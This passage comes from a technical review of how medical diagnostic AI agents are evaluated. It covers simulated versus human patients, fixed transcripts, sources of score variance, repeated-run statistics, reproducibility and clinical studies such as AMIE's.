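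| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.4% | 50.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 41.0% | 59.3% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.5% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 32.1% |

*Spearman's rank correlation* summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For these eight models it is 0.76 with 45 departments and 0.90 with 25. Pairing the columns as published gives 0.79 and 0.76, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

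GPT-4o comes first and Mixtral last with both patients, so the test reliably separates strong models from weak ones. It is less reliable for models in the middle of the ranking. With 45 departments, Gemma gains 18 points and rises from seventh place to fourth. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with 860 cases the sampling error in a single score is only about 1.7 points. Gemma was already 9 points ahead with the DeepSeek patient before asking any questions, so something besides the patient's answers, possibly the opening complaint, must also have differed between the runs.

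In AgentClinic's patient swap, GPT-4 did best as the doctor when a copy of itself played the patient. This test is less informative about rankings, because GPT-4 was the only doctor agent tested with all three patient models. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage when it plays both roles, because models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. Their results with GPT-3.5 don't support this, since it did marginally better as the doctor with a GPT-4 patient than with a GPT-3.5 patient. If GPT-4 gives more detailed answers as the patient, that would explain both results.

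To test for such an advantage, a builder could pair two models as doctor and patient in all four combinations. An advantage exists if each doctor agent does better with a patient played by the same model than the doctor's general strength and the patient's talkativeness would predict.

### Changing how the patient behaves

A cooperative patient can hide an agent's weaknesses even if every reply is accurate. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test based on general practice records, varies the simulated patient's personality, command of the language, memory for past events and degree of confusion. An impatient or distrustful patient gives the agent a different task from a clear and willing one. Two senior physicians audited complete interactions and found that the patients kept to their facts and personas. This shows that the model playing the patient followed its instructions,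 but not that its confused patients talk like real ones.

Schmidgall and colleagues gave AgentClinic's patients biases, such as distrust of the doctor or a belief that they already knew what was wrong. The average effects on accuracy were small. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48% with patients who made errors of judgement, and to 51.3% with patients prejudiced against the doctor. Mixtral's fell from 37% to 35% and 33%, respectively.

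These small drops don't show that the doctor agents can handle difficult patients, because the patients may not have been very difficult. When the instructions involved gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow them in 25 of 215 dialogues. In conversations with prejudiced patients, the researchers often saw no bias. Some instructions did have an effect, though. Patients who had diagnosed themselves rated their confidence in the doctor 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale. Before interpreting the doctor agent's accuracy, a builder should check that the patient behaved as instructed.

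The disclosure rule needs a similar test, because builders have to choose it without knowing exactly how much real patients volunteer. Suppose one doctor agent begins with open questions and another works through a checklist:

| Disclosure rule | Open questions | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: one fact per reply | 42% | 51% |
| Moderate: open questions bring out the main complaints | 53% | 54% |
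| Loose: open questions bring out most of the history | 66% | 57% |

In this invented example, the checklist agent does better under the strict rule and the open-question agent does better under the loose one. The builder can't tell which agent is better without knowing which rule best matches the patients the agent will meet. The choice of rule would matter much less if one agent led under all three. Publishing the results for each rule lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the rule.

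### The same faults in a fixed transcript

Fixed transcripts don't avoid these problems if a simulated patient helped write them. LingxiDiagBench used the same simulated patient in its live test and for the patient's side of its 16,000 synthetic dialogues. If that patient volunteers symptoms too early or describes them too typically, the transcripts contain the same faults, and every model gets the same unrealistic evidence on every run.

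In some ways, a simulated patient's faults are worse in a transcript than in a live test. A model reading a transcript can't ask a follow-up question about a vague or contradictory reply, as a doctor agent in a live test can. The faults are also harder to fix. The builder of a live test can replace the patient and rerun the test, but the builder of a fixed-transcript test has to regenerate all the dialogues, and scores from the old version are then no longer comparable.

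Faults in simulated patients can also spread to models trained on them. In another experiment in *The Average Patient*, a screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate than one trained on real respondents with the same totals, and its estimated probabilities were less reliable. Developers who train and test a diagnostic model on dialogues from the same simulated patient could miss this problem, because the model would have learned that patient's habits as well as medical knowledge.

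## Measuring how repeatable the scores are

Even with a perfect simulated patient, a model's score would vary slightly between runs on the same cases and between different sets of cases. Testers need to know how large each kind of variation is to judge whether a two-point lead could be due to chance, and to decide whether to spend their budget on more cases or more runs.

### Where the variation comes from

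| Source of variation | Live test | Fixed transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Yes | Yes |
| Randomness in the model under test | In its questions and its diagnosis | In its diagnosis only |
| Randomness in the simulated patient | Yes | None between runs |
| Randomness in the grader | Yes, if a model grades | Yes, if a model grades |
| Updates to hosted models | Can affect the doctor agent, the patient and the grader | Can affect the model under test and the grader |

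If language models wrote the transcripts, rerunning the test on a fixed set doesn't show how much the simulated patient's randomness affected the score. Each synthetic dialogue in LingxiDiagBench is one of many that the same two models could have produced from the same record. Every rerun uses that one dialogue, so the score barely changes, but a regenerated set might give a different score.

Saving the conversations from a live test lets researchers measure each source of variation in the scores separately. Grading the same answers again shows how much the grader varies. Having the doctor agent make a new diagnosis from its own saved interviews adds the variation in its reasoning, and repeating the interviews adds the variation in the questions and replies.

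### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of candidates, each with a probability. The *temperature* setting controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Ravenda and colleagues ran every model in Hx2Dx ARENA at temperature 0. For the patient, the data agent and the grader, they say they did this "to force deterministic outputs".

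But computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders and get two different totals in a common 16-bit number format. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks. In one of their examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers differed from that word on.

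The order of addition can change because a server processes several users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can give the same output every time for the same batch of requests, yet answer one of those requests differently when it is in another batch. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's finding that changing server load is the main reason hosted models' outputs vary. A tester can't control how many other people are using the service.

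Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Across the twelve, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 1.04 on a second mathematics set. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduced these to 0 and 0.12. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points for a coding agent even at temperature 0, with each test repeated ten times.

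Medical interviews may not vary by the same amount, but a long conversation has many chances to diverge. If each of 40 messages has a 1% chance of coming out differently, $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$ of conversations will change somewhere. Many of those will still end in the same diagnosis. Running a sample of cases twice and counting the changed diagnoses is a better guide to repeatability than the temperature setting.

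### The interval around a single run

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $N$ cases, with one run each, the approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}.$$

On Xu and colleagues' twelve-way task with synthetic patients, the best reported live accuracy was 28.5%, from Grok 4.1 Fast using the outline with retrieval. If the test had 200 cases, as the half-point steps in the scores suggest, the 95% interval is roughly 22% to 35%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second with 28.0%, which would be one fewer correct diagnosis. The top score is also the highest of 52 combinations of model and strategy, so luck probably contributed to it.

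GLM scored 54.4% on the 1,000 cases in Hx2Dx ARENA, with an interval of 3.1 points either way. Using five times as many cases would make the interval only about half as wide, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

Both intervals estimate how well the model would do in one run on new cases of the same kind, with the same simulated patient and grader. They don't account for errors in the simulation or for differences between published case reports and the patients in an ordinary clinic.

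### What repeated runs add

Repeating each case averages out the randomness of individual runs but leaves the choice of cases unchanged. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, as

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R}{N},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs per case. The between-case variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chance of success differs from one case to another. The within-case variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of solving a particular case in one run.

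Suppose a doctor agent solves half of its 200 cases 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%, and every case is 40 points away from that average, so $\sigma_b^2 = 0.4^2 = 0.16$. Within each case, $\sigma_w^2 = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. For one run and for five runs, the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.09}{200}} = 3.5 \text{ points} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.09/5}{200}} = 3.0 \text{ points}.$$

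If the tester cares only about these 200 cases, their differences in difficulty no longer count as error and $\sigma_b^2$ drops out:

| Runs per case | Standard error for new cases of the same kind | Standard error for the same 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 0 |

The middle column applies to claims about how well the agent diagnoses patients like these. The last column is for predicting how far the score will move if someone reruns the test. A developer needs the last column to tell whether an update changed the agent's performance on a fixed set of cases.

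A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 200 cases as 1,000 independent cases. This gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small for estimating performance on new cases and too large for estimating how much the score would vary if the same cases were run again. When Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, pooling the runs in this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the same problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

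If new cases cost nothing, 1,000 cases run once would be much better than 200 run five times, because the standard error for new cases would really be 1.6 points. But someone has to write and check each case. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2 \times \text{cost of a case}}{\sigma_b^2 \times \text{cost of a run}}}.$$

If a new case costs $40 and a conversation costs $1, the hypothetical agent should have about five runs per case. The exact number matters little, and two or three runs per case are enough for a first estimate of both variances.

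In the programming study, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Results may be less consistent in interviews. Johri and colleagues ran each of their 2,000 CRAFT-MD cases five times and published 95% intervals, whose widths fit a calculation that treats the case as the unit of analysis. GPT-4's multiple-choice intervals imply that differences between runs account for about a third of the single-run variance in interviews, but only about a twentieth on full cases. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but the three other models show the same pattern, so repeated runs are probably more useful in a live test than in a full-case test.

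The CRAFT-MD intervals for free-text answers can't be used this way because the supplement repeats the multiple-choice intervals next to the free-text scores. For example, GPT-4's free-text score of 48.6% on full cases appears with an interval of 80.4% to 83.7%.

### McNemar's test for paired formats

When the same model takes the same cases in two formats, *McNemar's test* uses only the cases where the result changed. If the format made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $n_{\text{full}}$ cases solved only from the full case and $n_{\text{live}}$ solved only in the live test, the usual statistic is

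$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{\text{full}} - n_{\text{live}})^2}{n_{\text{full}} + n_{\text{live}}},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few changes it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as Ravenda and colleagues did when comparing models with each other.

Take the earlier example of a model that solves 60 of 100 full cases but only 45 of them live:

| Solved only from the full case | Solved only live | $\chi^2$ | Exact p-value |
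|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.00006 |
| 30 | 15 | 5.0 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.5 | 0.08 |

The drop is 15 points in every row, but it is strong evidence in the first row and weak evidence in the last. Even a small p-value doesn't rule out other causes of a drop, such as a short turn limit.

McNemar's test takes one result per case and format. With several runs, the tester can instead calculate the share of correct runs for each case in each format, subtract one format's share from the other's, and find the average difference and its standard error across cases. Counting five runs of a case as five separate pairs would repeat the pooling mistake.

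The same method works for comparing two doctor agents, and repeating the runs helps much more there than it does for a single score. If the same cases are hard for both agents, the differences in difficulty cancel out and mostly run-to-run noise remains. Suppose two agents like the invented one had the same chance of success as each other on every case. Tested on the same cases, they would have a standard error of 3.0 points on their difference with one run each and 1.3 points with five. If each agent were tested on a separate set of 200 cases, the standard error would be 5.0 points with one run each.

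*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern in many tests. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models with around 50% accuracy typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant when they were compared as if they had answered separate problems. Comparing their results on each problem lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

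### Cases solved in every run

A patient usually has one consultation, so it matters whether an agent solves a case reliably or only sometimes. Three agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly:

| Chance of solving a case in one run | Accuracy | Cases solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for half the cases, 0% for the rest | 50% | 50% |
| 90% for half the cases, 10% for the rest | 50% | 30% |
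| 50% for every case | 50% | 3% |

The last agent might ask the invented teacher about elated mood in only half of its interviews. Its developers would want to know why it sometimes omits the question. The first agent instead fails the same half of its cases every time, so running it again won't help.

To estimate the chance that $k$ runs all succeed, a tester who has done $n$ runs of a case, $c$ of them successful, can use the formula

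$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and average the result over all cases. It gives the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which $\text{pass}^8$ is 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would manage eight in a row about 17% of the time. The formula is right on average over many cases and unreliable for a single case when $k$ is close to $n$.

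### What another tester needs in order to rerun the test

*Doctorina MedBench* shows how much can be lost when a test isn't properly archived. The company A.I. Doctor Medical Assist built the benchmark and used it to compare its own product with GPT-5. Each system tried 261 cases once. The product diagnosed 91.3% of the 254 cases that both systems completed, and GPT-5 diagnosed 86.6%. The comparison was uneven, since GPT-5 had only a two-sentence instruction to act as a doctor and make a diagnosis. GPT-5 averaged less than one exchange with the patient per case, while the product averaged almost twelve.

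The percentages correspond to about 232 and 220 correct diagnoses. McNemar's test uses the number of cases each system solved that the other missed, but *Doctorina MedBench* reports that the complete case-by-case results no longer exist. If the product solved 12 cases that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 solved none that the product missed, the p-value would be 0.0005. If those counts were 34 and 22, it would be about 0.14. Both patterns fit the published totals, so nobody can now tell whether the difference is statistically significant.

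The results exclude six cases that the product failed to finish and one that GPT-5 failed to finish. If unfinished cases counted as wrong, the product's lead would be between 2.3 and 5.0 points, depending on how the other system did on them. The developers argue that an unfinished run may be a sensible refusal to diagnose without enough information, which is a reason to report such runs separately.

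The archive also lacks the exact prompts for the simulated patient and the grader, the version of GPT-5, the temperature, the random seed and the original analysis code. The developers state that nobody can rerun the experiment exactly. They give no confidence intervals or p-values.

Saving all of this during the study takes little effort. The most useful records are the complete conversations, the grader's decision on each, and the exact version of every model. Even careful researchers can misreport versions. Johri and colleagues date their GPT-4 version to November 2024 in one place and November 2023 in another. Only the earlier date is possible, because the journal accepted the paper in October 2024.

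A model update can affect scores differently in the two formats. When Johri and colleagues replaced Mistral 7B version 1 with version 2, free-answer accuracy rose by 4.8 points on full cases and fell by 1.5 points in interviews. A tester therefore can't use the change in one format to correct an old score in the other.

The safest choice for the simulated patient and the grader is a model with downloadable weights, because the tester can keep the file. If the tester uses a hosted model, it should at least be a dated version, though the provider may eventually withdraw it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns of small changes in its models' output over time and provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track them. The tester can also rerun one unchanged doctor agent with every new batch. If its score shifts by more than it usually varies between runs, something else in the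 test has probably changed.

Public cases let others check the whole procedure but can end up in training data. Johri and colleagues wrote 100 private dermatology cases to guard against this, then published them with the paper, so they can't serve as private cases in later tests. A builder can publish a small set with complete conversations and keep the rest hidden. The builder can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that others can later confirm the cases stayed the same.

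Some variation will remain even with good records. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95-task test of tool-using agents 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If chance affected each task independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points at the runs' average accuracy. The excess could be due to chance, or something could have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a change in a service they all used. Spreading repeated runs over several days makes shared effects easier to notice.

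### What the runs cost

Johri and colleagues estimate that CRAFT-MD can process 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, limited mainly by the speed of the hosted models. At that rate, running 200 cases five times each would take five to seven hours for one doctor agent. Testing seven agents with two patient models would take about three to four days.

They compare this with about 500 hours for people to play the patients and 650 hours for experts to judge the conversations. The automated version still needs 15 to 16 hours of expert time. Part of the reduction in expert time comes from having experts read only 180 conversations and a language model grade the rest. At their estimate of four minutes per reading, with a third of the conversations read twice, the experts' reading takes 16 hours.

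A live test also uses much more computing than a transcript. Suppose an interview has 20 exchanges of 60 words each. A model given the transcript reads 1,200 words once. A doctor agent usually rereads the conversation before every question and again before the diagnosis, for a total of 12,600 words. The patient model also rereads the conversation in a similar way, along with the case description each time. A tester can therefore often run many repeated diagnoses from a saved interview with the computing that one live run uses.

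### Repeating a run and reproducing a conclusion

Repeating a test with the same patient model shows whether the score is stable, but the tester has to use a different patient model to find out whether the conclusion depends on it. In Liu and colleagues' referral test, one agent scored 18 points higher with a different patient model.

The variance formula can include this effect. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance in an agent's score caused by the choice of patient model, and $M$ the number of patient models. If every patient model plays each case $R$ times, then

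$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N M R} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M}.$$

Suppose the choice of patient model typically shifts the invented agent's score by 4 points. Running the 200 cases four times with one patient model gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Running them once with each of four patient models uses the same 800 conversations but reduces the standard error to 3.6 points. With a single patient model, the standard error can't fall below 4 points, however many cases or runs are added.

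This calculation treats the patient models as a varied sample. If they all reveal too much or describe every illness too typically, the scores obtained with them can agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction. Only a comparison with human patients can detect this error.

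## Comparing simulated consultations with human ones

Researchers have tested models with trained actors, members of the public who act out an assigned illness, volunteers who talk about their own lives, and clinic patients. Each successive group makes the test more like clinical practice but the correct diagnosis less certain, because a script specifies an actor's illness, whereas someone has to work out what is wrong with a patient.

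### Trained actors

Google taught AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients by training it on transcripts of real American consultations and on invented dialogues in which AMIE played every role, including the patient. Each round of training produced 11,686 of the invented dialogues.

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, then tested whether AMIE could interview people by comparing it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. For each scenario, a trained actor had two text-chat consultations, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and three specialists compared the lists with the diagnosis in the scenario.

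AMIE was more accurate than the physicians whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or up to the first ten. The physicians listed 5.36 diagnoses on average, so comparisons of longer lists favoured AMIE, but list length can't explain its lead on the first diagnosis. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

To find out where the lead came from, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose the same cases from the physicians' transcripts. A model graded the results. AMIE did about as well from the physicians' interviews as from its own, and better than the physicians did. In the earlier notation, with $\alpha$ for AMIE, $\beta$ for the physicians and the same actors throughout,

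$$V(\pi_\alpha, f_\alpha) \approx V(\pi_\beta, f_\alpha) > V(\pi_\beta, f_\beta).$$

AMIE probably asked questions about as well as the physicians but interpreted the answers better. If so, a fixed-transcript test built from the physicians' consultations would have predicted AMIE's live accuracy quite well. Such a test is only predictive for a model that interviews about as well as the recorded clinicians. Llama 4 Scout got about twice as many cases right from another model's interviews as from its own, so it would score much higher on good transcripts than in live consultations.

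The actors may also have made the questioning too easy. They said about as many words to AMIE as to the physicians, and AMIE could produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses from the first ten turns of either its own interviews or the physicians'. If an actor mentions the decisive facts early to anyone who asks sensible questions, a good interviewer has little chance to do better than an average one. The invented teacher, who mentions ten days of elation only when asked a specific question, would better distinguish good interviewers from weaker ones.

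The physicians can probably do better than they did in the trial. They typed instead of talking, and had only two practice sessions with the chat interface. Only ten of the scenarios were designed mainly to describe patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although primary care consists mostly of ruling out disease.

Later studies change some of these conditions but keep the actors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* spreads each case over three text-chat visits, about two days apart. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the physicians see and hear the actors. Across 100 scenarios, that study compares the physicians with two versions of AMIE, one limited to text and one that also uses video and sound.

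### Members of the public with an assigned illness

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested simulated patients more directly, because people and simulated users consulted the same models about the same cases. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses and emergencies. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

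In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the participant, with instructions to use lay language, keep its messages fairly short and add no new symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
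| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care. They did worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

The simulated users came closer than the full-case test to the human result for naming conditions, but they still overestimated it by more than 26 points. A builder could in principle subtract a constant error like that, but the simulation would also need to show which cases people find hard, and it mostly didn't.

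Bean and colleagues checked this by plotting people's accuracy against simulated users' accuracy on the ten scenarios and fitting a line for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users score ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score doesn't help predict the human one.

| Model consulted | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
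|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated users weakly predicted people's choice of care and did not predict their naming of conditions. The margins of error are wide because each line covers only ten scenarios, but none reaches 1. The simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, while people given the same scenario often disagreed.

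Examination questions were no better at predicting how well people did with the models' help. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to people's results.

These results don't transfer directly to a doctor agent, because the person gave the final answer in this study, not the model. The conversations allow a closer comparison, since the researchers also counted how often the model itself suggested a relevant condition:

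| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a person | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

This drop resembles the gathering loss, but with people in place of simulated patients. Command R+ was the worst of the three with the full scenario and the best in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error. Part of the drop comes from what people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from a full assessment.

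The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones from the model's suggestions. A live test that grades the model's own diagnosis doesn't measure this step.

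The study tested one simple kind of simulated user and three general chatbots from 2024. A simulated patient that leaves things out the way people do might predict human results better, and a system designed to interview might draw out more of the missing facts. Three models are too few to show whether simulated users rank models in the right order, which many test builders most want to know.

Even the human participants had an easier task than real patients do, because doctors had already put the symptoms into clear sentences for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap". Before describing their symptoms, patients have to notice that something is wrong and decide what to mention, and they may play the problem down or blame the wrong cause. The teacher wouldn't think of her ten elated days as a symptom, but a participant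 who read about them in a scenario would at least know that someone had thought them worth including.

### Volunteers describing their own lives

After developing their psychiatric system PsyCIDRA with simulated patients, Mohammadi and colleagues let adult volunteers in Iran talk to it about themselves, without a script, in Persian text chats. The analysis covers 101 people. The full system interviewed 49 of them, and the plain version from the simulated tests interviewed the other 52.

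Nobody knew these people's diagnoses in advance, so two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which one. They didn't know which version had conducted the interview or what the system had concluded. The full system agreed with them on whether to offer a diagnosis in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%), and the plain version in 34 of 52 (65.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 31 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

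A second comparison avoids the problem of different volunteers, because the diagnosing agents from both versions read all 101 transcripts. The psychologists thought 58 of these didn't support a diagnosis. The full system's agent also withheld a diagnosis for 39 of the 58, and the plain agent for 27. On the other 43 transcripts, the two agents were nearly equal. The full system's agent put the psychologists' diagnosis first 29 times, and the plain agent did so 26 times.

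In consultations with people, the main benefit was therefore knowing when not to diagnose. Tests with simulated patients couldn't have revealed this, because every simulated patient was based on a case with a diagnosis. Developers who expect many users without a disorder need to include simulated patients without one.

Psychologists had rated the two interviewers about equally on diagnostic questioning when the patients were simulated. With the volunteers, they again preferred the full system's rapport and flow but rated its diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the plain one's (3.53 out of 5 compared with 3.68), so the tools that had made the interviews more pleasant apparently didn't make them more thorough.

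The psychologists had only the system's own transcript to go on, so they could agree with the system even when its diagnosis was wrong. If the teacher volunteered for the study and the system never asked her about elated mood, both the system and the psychologists would conclude that she has depression, and their agreement would count as a success. Because the study can't detect diagnoses missed this way, it is a much better test of how the system interprets its interviews than of how it conducts them.

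Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent assessments. A clinician who interviewed each volunteer separately, without seeing the transcript, could find out about the elated days. The system's diagnosis would then count as wrong, and the transcript would show that the system had never asked about them.

### Patients in clinics

AMIE's first study with real patients took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it. The study mainly tested whether this was safe and practical, and no physician had to intervene under its stopping rules. With 100 conversations, the true rate of such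 interventions could still be about 3%.

Accuracy was a secondary measure. Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of them and first for 56%.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. The clinic's doctors received its transcript, including its suggestions, before they saw the patient. In 57% of the survey responses from doctors who had been able to read it, the doctor said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was compared with a clinician's judgement. Its accuracy tended to be higher for those patients,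 as we would expect if it had influenced the clinicians. But those patients may also have had simpler illnesses, and the difference wasn't significant. Withholding the transcript from a random half of the doctors would show whether it affected their diagnoses.

Evaluators who didn't know whether AMIE or a doctor had written each list of diagnoses rated AMIE's about as highly as the doctors'. The doctors had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript. Their plans did better on cost and practicality.

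The Boston results can't show how well AMIE's scores with actors predict its scores with patients, because the cases differed and AMIE ran on a newer model. But the patients rated AMIE's conversation lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Unlike actors, who have no secrets at stake, patients who distrust the system may withhold information.

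Two patients turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their appointment, one with a pregnancy-related problem and the other with a mental health problem. The study excluded both topics, so it didn't count their conversations. A simulated patient, by contrast, usually opens with the complaint that leads to the reference diagnosis. The study also excluded emergencies and required patients to have a laptop or desktop computer, so it provides little evidence about the people who might find such a system hardest to use.

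Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both a fixed test and a live one in *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, a study of dizziness clinics. They gave ten models 227 completed questionnaires about patients' symptoms. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, diagnosed 69.6% correctly, compared with 63.9% for a majority vote of five specialists. An agent running on DeepSeek-R1 then interviewed 176 patients at five Chinese hospitals and matched the specialist's final diagnosis in 79.5% of cases.

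Accuracy was ten points higher with interviewing, but the two tests used different patients, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of interviewing. Experts had written 89 of the 227 questionnaires to add rarer disorders, and the live analysis left out 14 patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain. Accuracy also varied by illness, from 43 of 44 patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a common inner-ear disorder, to 19 of 28 with a type of long-lasting dizziness, so a change in the mix of patients can easily change the overall accuracy. A nurse read out the questions and typed in the answers, leaving out filler words and self-corrections, which gave the agent cleaner language than patients would type themselves.

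The reference diagnosis is a strength of this study because the specialists examined the patients, used whatever tests they needed and didn't see the agent's answer. If the agent missed a diagnosis because it failed to ask an important question, the specialist could still find it, and the agent would be marked wrong. To compare the formats properly, Lu and colleagues could also have the 176 patients fill in the questionnaire and run the same model on both formats.

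The largest of these trials instead measured consultation length and how patients and doctors rated the process. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their carers at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot called PreA. PreA took a history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used it on their own, at 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41. Patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor, and doctors rated the reports much higher for coordinating care than the usual referral information, which contained only age and sex.

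The trial doesn't establish how accurate the chatbot's diagnoses were. The diagnoses matched the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases checked, but most of the remaining cases had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. The specialists had also read the chatbot's report first. The trial does provide good evidence that the chatbot shortens consultations, a benefit that neither a transcript score nor a simulated consultation would have measured.

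Randomised evidence about AMIE may follow. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that, subject to ethical approval, a study will compare AI with standard practice in online care for patients of the American healthcare company Included Health.

### Doctors tested on paper and in person

Researchers have studied the same problem in human doctors for much longer. A doctor may know how to treat the patient in a vignette but treat a similar patient in the clinic differently. To compare the two, researchers send an unannounced standardised patient to the doctor's clinic and give the same doctor a matching vignette.

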